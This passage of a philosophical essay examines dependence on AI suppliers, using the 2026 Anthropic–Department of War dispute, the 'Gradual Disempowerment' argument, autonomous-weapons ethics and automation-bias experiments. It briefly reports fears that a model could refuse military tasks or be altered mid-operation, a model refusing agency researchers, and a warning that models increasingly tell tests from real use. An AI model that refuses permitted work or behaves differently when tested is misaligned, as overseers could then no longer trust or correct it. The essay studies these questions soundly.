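People depend less on a supplier when they have substitutes and can switch easily. Limits on when the supplier can withdraw what it provides reduce its power over them. A right to contest decisions, which some laws give people for automated decisions, makes that power less arbitrary.

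A substitute may exist but be little use if switching to it costs too much, so switching needs its own test. Suppose a hospital pays 100 units a year for scheduling software. A rival sells equally good software at the same price, but moving the records costs 300 units. If the hospital expects to need such software for ten years, its current supplier can raise the price to almost 130 units a year, or make the service worse by an equivalent amount, before switching becomes worthwhile. If moving the records cost only 20 units, the limit would be 102.

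A dependence can fail some of these tests and still be acceptable. Most households can't choose their water company and can't do without water. But the company can't treat them however it likes if a regulator caps its prices and courts will hear their complaints. The view therefore doesn't require households to supply their own water.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

An army that depends on private AI suppliers faces the same questions, and a dispute in 2026 brought them into court. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop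 its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. He supported the restriction on surveillance because, he argued, AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose.

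The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier could hold a veto over the department. He later wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits only if the department telephoned for permission in real time. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

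Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the department's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days. The day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

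The two statutes led to opposite rulings. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under a law about sabotage by adversaries, along with the wider ban on contractors. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company due process. She also noted that threatening to compel a company's services as essential to national security is hard to reconcile with fearing that the company is a saboteur.

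On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this statute too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority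 Under FASCSA* (2026).

The department can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling still blocks the broader ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two restrictions in Lin's account of the negotiations.

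### Could the department leave?

Hegseth said in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, so the department seems to have had substitutes for most work, though this is less clear for the disputed uses. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. If those terms mean what they appear to mean, replacing Anthropic with OpenAI would not free the department from such limits. Switching to another large language model would not satisfy Illich either, because the department would still have a black box. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

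*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models, more than six months after Hegseth's order. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the armed forces used those models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with the company had collapsed. Six months is quick for a large bureaucracy but very slow for a commander whose system fails during a battle. A smaller country's armed forces, with less money and fewer engineers, might have taken longer.

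The government also still wanted some of Anthropic's products. In December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun offering Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for finding software vulnerabilities, to approved US public-sector security teams. Some participants in an earlier trial said they had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in four months, though Anthropic has not said how many were serious. A supplier gains power when its product is the best available for an urgent task, though these results don't prove that the model has no substitute.

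The evidence on withdrawal favours Anthropic more than Michael's memorandum suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and can't see what users type. Its two restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. In this respect, reliance on a deployed Claude model is closer to Rousseau's dependence on things than reliance on a remotely controlled tractor is.

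But a supplier can also exercise power before delivery, through how it trains a model, and afterwards, by declining to provide the next one. The appeals court's majority relied on the first possibility. As evidence that Claude might refuse a military task, it cited an occasion when the model would not answer researchers at a government agency. Lin had given little weight to what appears to be the same incident, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. She also pointed out that the department tests each model before use, and that the record contained no explanation of why testing would miss hidden flaws. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *International AI Safety Report*, where they warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies to every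 supplier's models.

The department could contest Anthropic's terms by negotiating or buying elsewhere, and Anthropic could go to court. But Americans whom the government might watch, and people who might be near an autonomous weapon's target, had no part in the contract. Each side accused the other of wanting power that nobody could check, and each had a point. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how to fight a war, because voters and courts can restrain it. That claim is weaker where the law has fallen behind the technology, as Amodei says it has on surveillance. But legislation would protect the public better than a company's terms of service, which the company can change.

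A state can limit this kind of dependence by keeping several suppliers and practising moving between them, much as a sensible navy keeps a backup for satellite navigation. This is more practical than refusing the technology, which would end the dependence but could leave citizens vulnerable to less scrupulous rivals. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* argues that leaving them vulnerable in this way is also a moral failure.

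### Societies that stop needing their people

Armed forces can at least look for another supplier. A whole society has nowhere else to go if it comes to depend on AI for most of its work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies in this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

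1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting, buying and protesting, and partly because they need people to take part. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them for long.
2. AI may come to do most of this work better or more cheaply than people.
3. Competition will then push firms and states to replace people, since those that hold back will fall behind.
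4. As these institutions need people less, they will have less reason to serve them. People will also lose means of influence such as wages, strikes and refusing to fight.
5. The losses will reinforce one another. Firms with few workers can still lobby governments, and governments that live off taxes on AI can neglect voters. AI systems that produce much of the culture may change what people ask for.
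6. Eventually people may be unable to regain their influence, and could even lose the resources they need to live.

Oil states offer a rough parallel. Political scientists have long suspected that governments funded by oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens than governments that have to tax them, though they disagree about how strong the effect is.

The most serious published objection to the paper comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He doubted that this kind of failure would happen if developers could make each system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He argued that people who own shares and land could then have AI systems manage those assets in their interest, and could tell the systems to help them regain influence if they saw they were losing it.

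This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, because on this account the owners of capital would have the means and a motive to keep control. It is much less reassuring for a cleaner who owns no shares, since she might have an excellent AI adviser and still have nothing to bargain with once nobody needs her work. Competition could also weaken the owners' control, if owners who approve whatever their systems propose get richer than those who insist on understanding it first.

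The cleaner would still have a vote. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent, because governments court them even though rich economies hardly need their labour. But workers put up with the cost of pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The most uncertain part of the argument is whether votes would keep their force without such ties, and present figures can't settle it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, which shows how fast people have adopted AI but not whether they have lost any influence.

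### Traders depend on each other too

A defender of dependence can reply that all trade creates it, and that this is one of trade's advantages. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce leads nations towards peace because buyer and seller need each other. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a tradesman with many customers is obliged to them all but not absolutely dependent on any one. On this account, the danger is depending on one powerful party, and self-sufficiency is a poor way to avoid it.

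Smith's point supports the test about substitutes. Montesquieu's point applies best when the two sides need each other about equally. Albert Hirschman showed in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade in 1938, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but only Germany could threaten to stop it.

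The Anthropic dispute shows how hard it can be to tell which side has more power. The department needed Claude during a war, and for a while it could not easily stop using it. But it could do Anthropic far more harm than cancelling a contract worth up to $200 million would, by telling every military contractor to stop dealing with the company. Their need for each other didn't prevent the quarrel. Much of the restraint came from rival suppliers, who gave the department an alternative, and from a judge, who stopped the wider boycott.

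Kulveit and colleagues could accept everything Montesquieu said about trade. Employers and governments have had to bargain with ordinary people because they depended on their work, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that this dependence could one day end.

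## Decisions that some hold should never be left to machines

Some philosophers think people should make certain decisions however reliable machines are. They would forbid an army to let a weapon choose whom to kill even if the weapon passed every test described so far. Such a weapon would save more lives than it took, its operators would trust it exactly as far as its record justified and still think for themselves, and no supplier could switch it off. Some critics take the same view of prison sentencing, but philosophers have developed it most fully for killing in war.

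Many campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians well enough. Better engineering might answer this objection, since it is about reliability. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) explains that the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser found earlier objections tended to be contingent in this way. An objection to letting machines make the decision at all has to apply even to a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Robert Sparrow has offered two such arguments, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have offered another.

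### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whom a court should try when the pilot is a machine. Sparrow's argument runs:

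1. A method of fighting is just only if someone can normally answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a weapon really chooses its own targets, neither its programmers nor its commander controls the choice, so neither can fairly answer for it.
3. The weapon can't answer for it either, because nobody can punish a machine.
4. Armies therefore should not use weapons that really choose their own targets.

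The first premise is about respect as well as deterrence. Sparrow thinks that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. To support the second, he compares blaming programmers for what a learning machine does to blaming parents for what their grown children do. An officer is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but a shell, unlike a learning machine, doesn't choose its target. On the third, Sparrow thinks that docking a robot's wages or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that people took seriously. An army would then have to mourn the robots it lost, which would remove its main reason for building them.

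Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks the argument is incoherent because it assumes a machine can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. In his view, either the weapon decides and is responsible, or people made the decisions when they built and deployed it. But Sparrow gives the example of a child soldier, who makes real choices that his commander doesn't control, yet is too young to be fully responsible for them.

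The example also suggests a better reply. The commander is to blame for sending a child to fight, even though the child pulled the trigger, and an officer can likewise answer for sending a machine. *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) points out that even when a weapon acts alone, someone has planned the operation, set its limits and deployed the weapon. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke) argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens) proposes that a sufficiently senior person accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

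Agreeing to take the blame for a weapon does not make the blame fair. If a general accepts responsibility for a weapon and it does something nobody could have foreseen, convicting him of murder would make him a scapegoat. But using a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict is reckless, and he can be held responsible for that. If tests have shown roughly how often the weapon makes mistakes and of what kind, he can be held responsible for taking that risk, as he would be with artillery. Nobody is to blame only when a well-tested weapon, used carefully, fails in a rare and unexpected way. Sparrow accepts that every war includes some deaths for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. His argument is therefore good against unpredictable weapons but weak against predictable ones.

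Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace much of this dispute to older disagreements about responsibility. People who think blame requires control over the outcome will find more responsibility gaps than people who think accepting a role is enough.

The argument would also rule out anti-personnel mines, because nobody decides who steps on them, and Sparrow welcomes that result. Self-driving cars are a harder case for the argument. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observes that when such a car kills someone, blaming the car, its manufacturer or its owner raises much the same difficulty as blaming a military robot, its programmer or its commander. Yet philosophers who write about cars try to solve the problem, while those who write about weapons often treat it as grounds for a ban.

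Dombrovszki is right that this is a double standard, at least for accidents. A war crime calls for a culprit in a way that a road accident doesn't, because an insurance payout is not an adequate response to a massacre. But most wrongful deaths caused by a well-tested weapon would also be accidents. In both cases, the sensible response to a possible gap in responsibility is to decide who will answer for the machine before anyone switches it on.

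### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's other argument would apply even if an officer took full responsibility. It starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's account of the rules of war, which holds that soldiers owe their enemies respect as people even while trying to kill them. On this account, an attack must be aimed at the target as a person, who could recognise himself as its object. A simple version of the argument would be that when a robot picks a target, no person decides that he should die, so nobody stands in any relationship to him.

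Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, finds this version doubtful. An officer who launches a robot may simply be using a tool to kill people she can't identify. Officers already do that when they send a cruise missile to a set of coordinates, and mines kill whoever happens to tread on them. If respect is possible there, it is hard to see why a robot makes it impossible. He therefore relies on what the use of robots expresses:

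1. Soldiers must treat their enemies in ways compatible with respect for their humanity.
2. What counts as respectful depends partly on what people widely understand as respectful.
3. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows profound disrespect for the value of his life.
4. Sending a robot to kill someone is therefore wrong, however accurately it aims.

The treatment of corpses supports the second premise. Mutilating a dead enemy is a war crime, even though it causes him no pain and customs differ about what counts as mutilation. Since the argument concerns what people express by using robots, it doesn't depend on evidence of how well the robots perform. It also doesn't apply to cruise missiles, as long as people don't feel the same way about them as they do about robots.

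The argument depends on public feeling, which Sparrow admits makes it much weaker than critics might like. People can get used to weapons. Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139, but hardly anyone now regards it as more disrespectful than a longbow. If people who had grown up with robots felt the same about them, the third premise would be false and the objection would no longer hold. Opposition to a weapon can also grow, as it did with poison gas, and Sparrow hopes that campaigners will achieve the same for robots. For now, the argument gives armies a real reason to hold back, but hardly one that could outweigh many lives.

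Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, base their objection to these weapons on a kind of contract between soldiers. On this account, soldiers who go to war give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. A commander can't pass the resulting permission on to a robot. This would explain why a robot differs from a long-range missile that a person has aimed. But no soldier signed such a contract, and it is unclear why its unwritten terms should require a human to do the aiming. A conscript choosing the terms might care more about whether the other side will accept his surrender.

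### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), whom Dombrovszki quotes at length, imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country that is defending itself against an invasion. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but the fact that something would hurt them gives him no reason not to do it. He kills many enemy soldiers and keeps to the laws of war, though only because he likes following orders. If his presence on the battlefield is troubling, Purves and colleagues argue, a robot's should be too:

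1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons. It may avoid bombing a school, but not because it sees that the children's lives matter.
3. There is therefore always something wrong with leaving such decisions to a machine, even one that decides as well as a person would.

They do not conclude that armies must never use such weapons. A robot that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might be the better choice, though the objection would still count against using it.

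Dombrovszki doubts the first premise. Just war theory traditionally requires right intention of the leaders who take a country to war, not of every private who obeys them. He thinks it may be enough if commanders give their orders for good reasons. He also points out that armies want robots to resemble the sociopath in this respect, following directions without anger or frustration.

The premise is even harder to accept when we consider ordinary soldiers. Many shoot because they are frightened, or because a sergeant told them to, and few people would say this makes an otherwise lawful shot wrong. The sociopath may trouble us mainly because we suspect he would shoot prisoners just as calmly if ordered to. If we could be certain that he wouldn't, we might still want to avoid him, but it is not clear that the people he killed would have more to complain about than those killed by other soldiers.

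Self-driving cars can also face a choice between lives, such as whether to swerve away from a child and into a cyclist. Purves and colleagues argue that the cases differ because cars have peaceful purposes and rarely make such choices, whereas autonomous weapons would kill regularly. Dombrovszki answers that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should count only wrongful deaths, which narrows the gap between cars and weapons. This misses the point made by Purves and colleagues, who think that even lawful killing requires the right reasons. But he is right that they don't say how many lethal choices would be too many.

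The objection that a machine might decide for the wrong reasons doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which makes no decisions, but strangely it does apply to a more intelligent mine that spares children. Purves and colleagues accept this, and reply that the ability to spare children would count in the intelligent mine's favour. Most people would surely prefer that mine, which suggests that a machine's lack of moral reasons matters much less than whom it kills.

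### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks critics should compare robots with real soldiers instead of an ideal one. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* reports a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army's Surgeon General. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Fewer than half (47% of soldiers and 38% of marines) thought that troops owed civilians dignity and respect, and 17% overall thought that troops should treat every civilian as an insurgent. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

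Arkin gives several reasons why machines might eventually do better than human soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It can carry sensors that see through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It feels no anger when soldiers in its unit are killed. It also need not ignore evidence that contradicts earlier assumptions, a failing Arkin thinks contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and they might commit fewer if they knew it was watching.

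He expects robots to behave better than people, but not perfectly. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* likewise takes the average soldier as the standard. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to send a soldier or a robot into a village, since both are imperfect.

The survey shows that soldiers often fall short, but not that robots would do better. A robot that never kicks anyone out of frustration might still mistake a folded umbrella for a rifle. Arkin also repeats the claim that only 15% of American soldiers interviewed after Second World War engagements had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned the figure, but any reluctance to kill also protects people. Some soldiers refuse to carry out a massacre, while an army that wanted one could build robots that wouldn't refuse.

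In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin concedes that his laboratory has taken baby steps, with a prototype tested only in simulation. He does not expect success to come soon or easily, and he expects it only in narrow situations where robots work alongside soldiers. He supported a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous weapons until they could meet international standards, but he does not want governments to ban them before anyone has found out whether they could protect civilians better.

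Sparrow agrees that robots might identify targets more reliably than people do in a marked-off area of sea or desert, because few civilians travel by submarine, and tanks and fighter aircraft look unlike most other things. Elsewhere he thinks the difficulties are enormous. In many parts of the world men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and a badly wounded soldier, whom it is illegal to attack, may look just like one lying in ambush. A robot would also have to judge how many civilian deaths an attack could justify, which depends on the target's value at that moment and whether there is another way to destroy it.

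Robots are likely to be most accurate where there are few civilians to save, which is a problem for Arkin's case. To save many, they would have to outperform soldiers in crowded streets, where accuracy is hardest to achieve.

### Whether refusing a better weapon wrongs anyone

Suppose that engineers solve the problem, and that in 1,000 strikes around a town, soldiers would wrongly kill 30 residents while an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill ten. An army that refused the weapon on principle would wrongly kill 20 more residents. Arkin thinks armies might then be morally obliged to use it, and compares this with Human Rights Watch's call for armies to use precision-guided bombs in cities.

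In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that any case for banning these weapons must outweigh strong moral reasons to develop them, even leaving aside cost and military advantage. He gives two such reasons. The weapons would spare soldiers physical danger and the psychological and moral injuries of killing. And because nobody inside them needs protecting, armies could use them to fight in less lethal ways, which would also benefit enemy soldiers.

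Sparrow objects that soldiers who negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse themselves by pointing out that others kill three. He suggests that when innocent lives are at stake, the proper standard may be perfection. He is right that nobody may kill carelessly just because others are more careless. But an army that has tested its weapon thoroughly and uses it with care is not necessarily negligent when the weapon makes a mistake. And if perfection were the standard, it would also rule out sending soldiers, because they would kill civilians too.

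A further question is whether refusing the weapon would wrong anyone or only lead to a worse outcome. Nobody can say in advance which 20 people would die, but every resident would face a risk of 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and each could fairly ask why the army had chosen to triple it. It would be a poor answer to say that the army wanted a human being to kill the enemy.

Sparrow considers a related argument from consent. Some writers claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did more damage. He replies that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. He is right, so the civilians' preference can't justify the attack, but it still matters. A mugger who lets his victim choose between being threatened with a knife and with a gun is no less guilty for asking, but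 he behaves even worse if he then ignores the answer.

Sparrow reached a much firmer conclusion about cars, arguing with Mark Howard in 2017 that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it will be wrong to let people drive, because each human driver will be like a drunk robot. He can consistently treat weapons differently, because armies mean to kill enemy soldiers and owe them respect, whereas nobody means to kill pedestrians. But the residents of the town are like the pedestrians, since nobody means to kill them either. When the soldier's claim to be killed by a person rather than a machine conflicts with a resident's claim not to be killed, the resident's is surely stronger, because the soldier will be attacked either way.

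Outside war, some lawyers also defend a right to have a human being make important decisions about one's life. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argued that people might be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a machine whose designers have adjusted its errors with fairness and privacy in mind. If he is right, a prisoner whom a tired parole board wrongly keeps in jail could complain that the board ignored a machine that makes such decisions better.

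These arguments assume that the choice of weapon doesn't affect how often an army fights. Sparrow fears that robotic weapons of all kinds will make war more likely, because governments would risk fewer of their own soldiers. In the example, the autonomous weapon would save lives only if the army carried out fewer than three times as many strikes. At 4,000 strikes it would kill 40 residents, more than the soldiers would have killed in 1,000. Dombrovszki replies that the same worry applies to gunpowder and every other military advantage, so it would rule out nearly all new weapons. The worry may still be justified, even though it isn't specific to robots.

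### Tracking and tracing

If the case for a total ban is weaker than it looks, people still need some way of telling acceptable delegation from abdication. Many critics and some diplomats ask for "meaningful human control", though Royakkers and Olsthoorn complained that nobody had satisfactorily defined it for killer robots. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which people control what they do if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

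- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its operators, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a captain sends a drone to patrol a valley for six hours and destroy any rocket launcher it finds. The drone detects a lorry carrying long tubes beside a farmhouse and fires. The tubes are pipes for a well, and the strike kills two drillers.

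The captain wants to destroy launchers but also has a reason not to kill villagers. If the drone goes only by the shape of the load, it does not track that reason, because it would have fired no matter who was standing there. Watching the whole flight on a screen would not have given her control in this sense unless she could recognise the pipes and stop the attack in time. A drone that held its fire until it had seen the lorry launch something would do better, but tracking also depends on what the drone would do if the facts changed. If the two sides signed a ceasefire in the third hour and nobody could tell the drone, it would again fail to track her reasons.

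Tracing depends on what people knew. Suppose the engineer who trained the drone knew that it confused pipes with launchers, but did not know where the army would send it. The captain knew that the valley was full of people digging wells, but nobody had told her that the drone made this mistake. Together they knew enough to prevent the deaths, but neither could have foreseen them, so the drone fails the tracing condition. If the maker had warned the army and the army had trained the captain, she could have kept the drone out of the valley, and she would have been responsible for the deaths if she hadn't.

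Someone can be accountable for what an autonomous weapon does even if the weapon fails to protect bystanders. If a captain sends out a drone knowing that it does not take bystanders into account, the captain can be blamed for the harm, but nearby villagers are no safer. Finding someone who will accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does therefore solves only half the problem.

This account suits the purpose better than a flat prohibition. It explains what is wrong with mines, which respond to hardly any of the reasons their owners have, and it permits self-driving cars if they are good enough. But it doesn't specify how many reasons a weapon must track, or how reliably. It also permits, in principle, a weapon that kills while nobody is watching. Sparrow could accept that such a weapon leaves no responsibility gap and still find it disrespectful, and Purves and colleagues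 would still say that it doesn't act for the right reasons.

### When a person approves each strike

Sparrow accepts that armies could avoid his problem for a while if the drone only recommended targets and the captain had to approve each strike. But he doubts that they would keep this requirement, because battles are speeding up, enemies can jam the link to the operator, and a weapon that must wait for permission may lose to one that doesn't have to.

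He also thinks a version of the problem remains. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar signals into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if the icon is wrong it may be unfair to blame him, because he had no other way of knowing who was there. If the captain sees only a red square and the words "launcher, 94%", she is in the same position. Her approval allows the army to blame her even if she is not responsible.

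The other two arguments give similar results. Having a person decide that the people by the lorry should die seems more respectful than leaving it to the drone, but not by much if she is approving her fortieth square of the morning. Her reasons may also be no better than the machine's if she can only say that she followed its recommendation. Royakkers and Olsthoorn warn that operators who fight from behind a screen can become morally and emotionally disengaged. They think responsible decisions require real control and a vivid awareness of what is at stake.

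People who hold this view therefore still object to approval that is only a formality. They have much less reason to object if the captain can see the lorry for herself, has time to think, and can refuse without getting into trouble, because she would then be taking advice and making the decision herself. But if the tubes do belong to a launcher, it may fire on a town while she is looking.

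## Can people tell when a system is wrong?

Matching trust to reliability requires people to follow a system when it is likely to be right and overrule it when it isn't. The agronomist could do this because her weed program was weak on hill farms and she could see where each photograph came from. Most users get no such clue. A doctor whose system gives a confident but wrong diagnosis has to notice from the case itself that something doesn't fit. In experiments, people often miss such errors, though how often varies greatly.

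### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias covers two kinds of error: following a system's wrong advice (commission) and missing a problem the system didn't flag (omission). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, and some had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always right, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two times in three.

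Errors of omission are easy to overlook because there is no bad advice to point to. They also happen outside simulators. Software for reading mammograms marks areas that look suspicious, and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had caught unaided. Most recent experiments still test only errors of commission, probably because it is easy to give someone a wrong answer and see whether they accept it.

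People can agree with a system without relying on it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, therefore describes a stricter measure of reliance that counts only cases where wrong advice leads someone to change a correct first answer.

People can also rely too little on a system, rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often refused to use it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect program if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

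Doctors may have made this error in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Aversion may explain why the doctors gained so little from the model, but Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, mention another explanation, that the doctors didn't know how to prompt it well.

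The same doctor can sometimes follow a system's wrong advice and at other times reject its good advice. Making her more sceptical would reduce the first error but increase the second, so an experiment that tests her only on wrong advice can't show whether she has become better at judging the system or just more suspicious of it.

### Experiments with planted errors

Wrong suggestions from a system can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion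 was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the three sound cases, they lowered scores on the flawed ones by about 28 points. The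 effect was presumably larger among doctors who read the wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes.

That trial had no group without access to ChatGPT. The doctors who received wrong advice also missed out on the right advice that the others got, so some of the gap may reflect lost help rather than harm from the wrong advice. Separating the two requires an unaided group. Shaw and Nave included such a group in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Participants answered trick questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and some could consult an AI assistant. Accurate advice raised their scores, and faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant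 also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's answer with little scrutiny and letting it override one's own.

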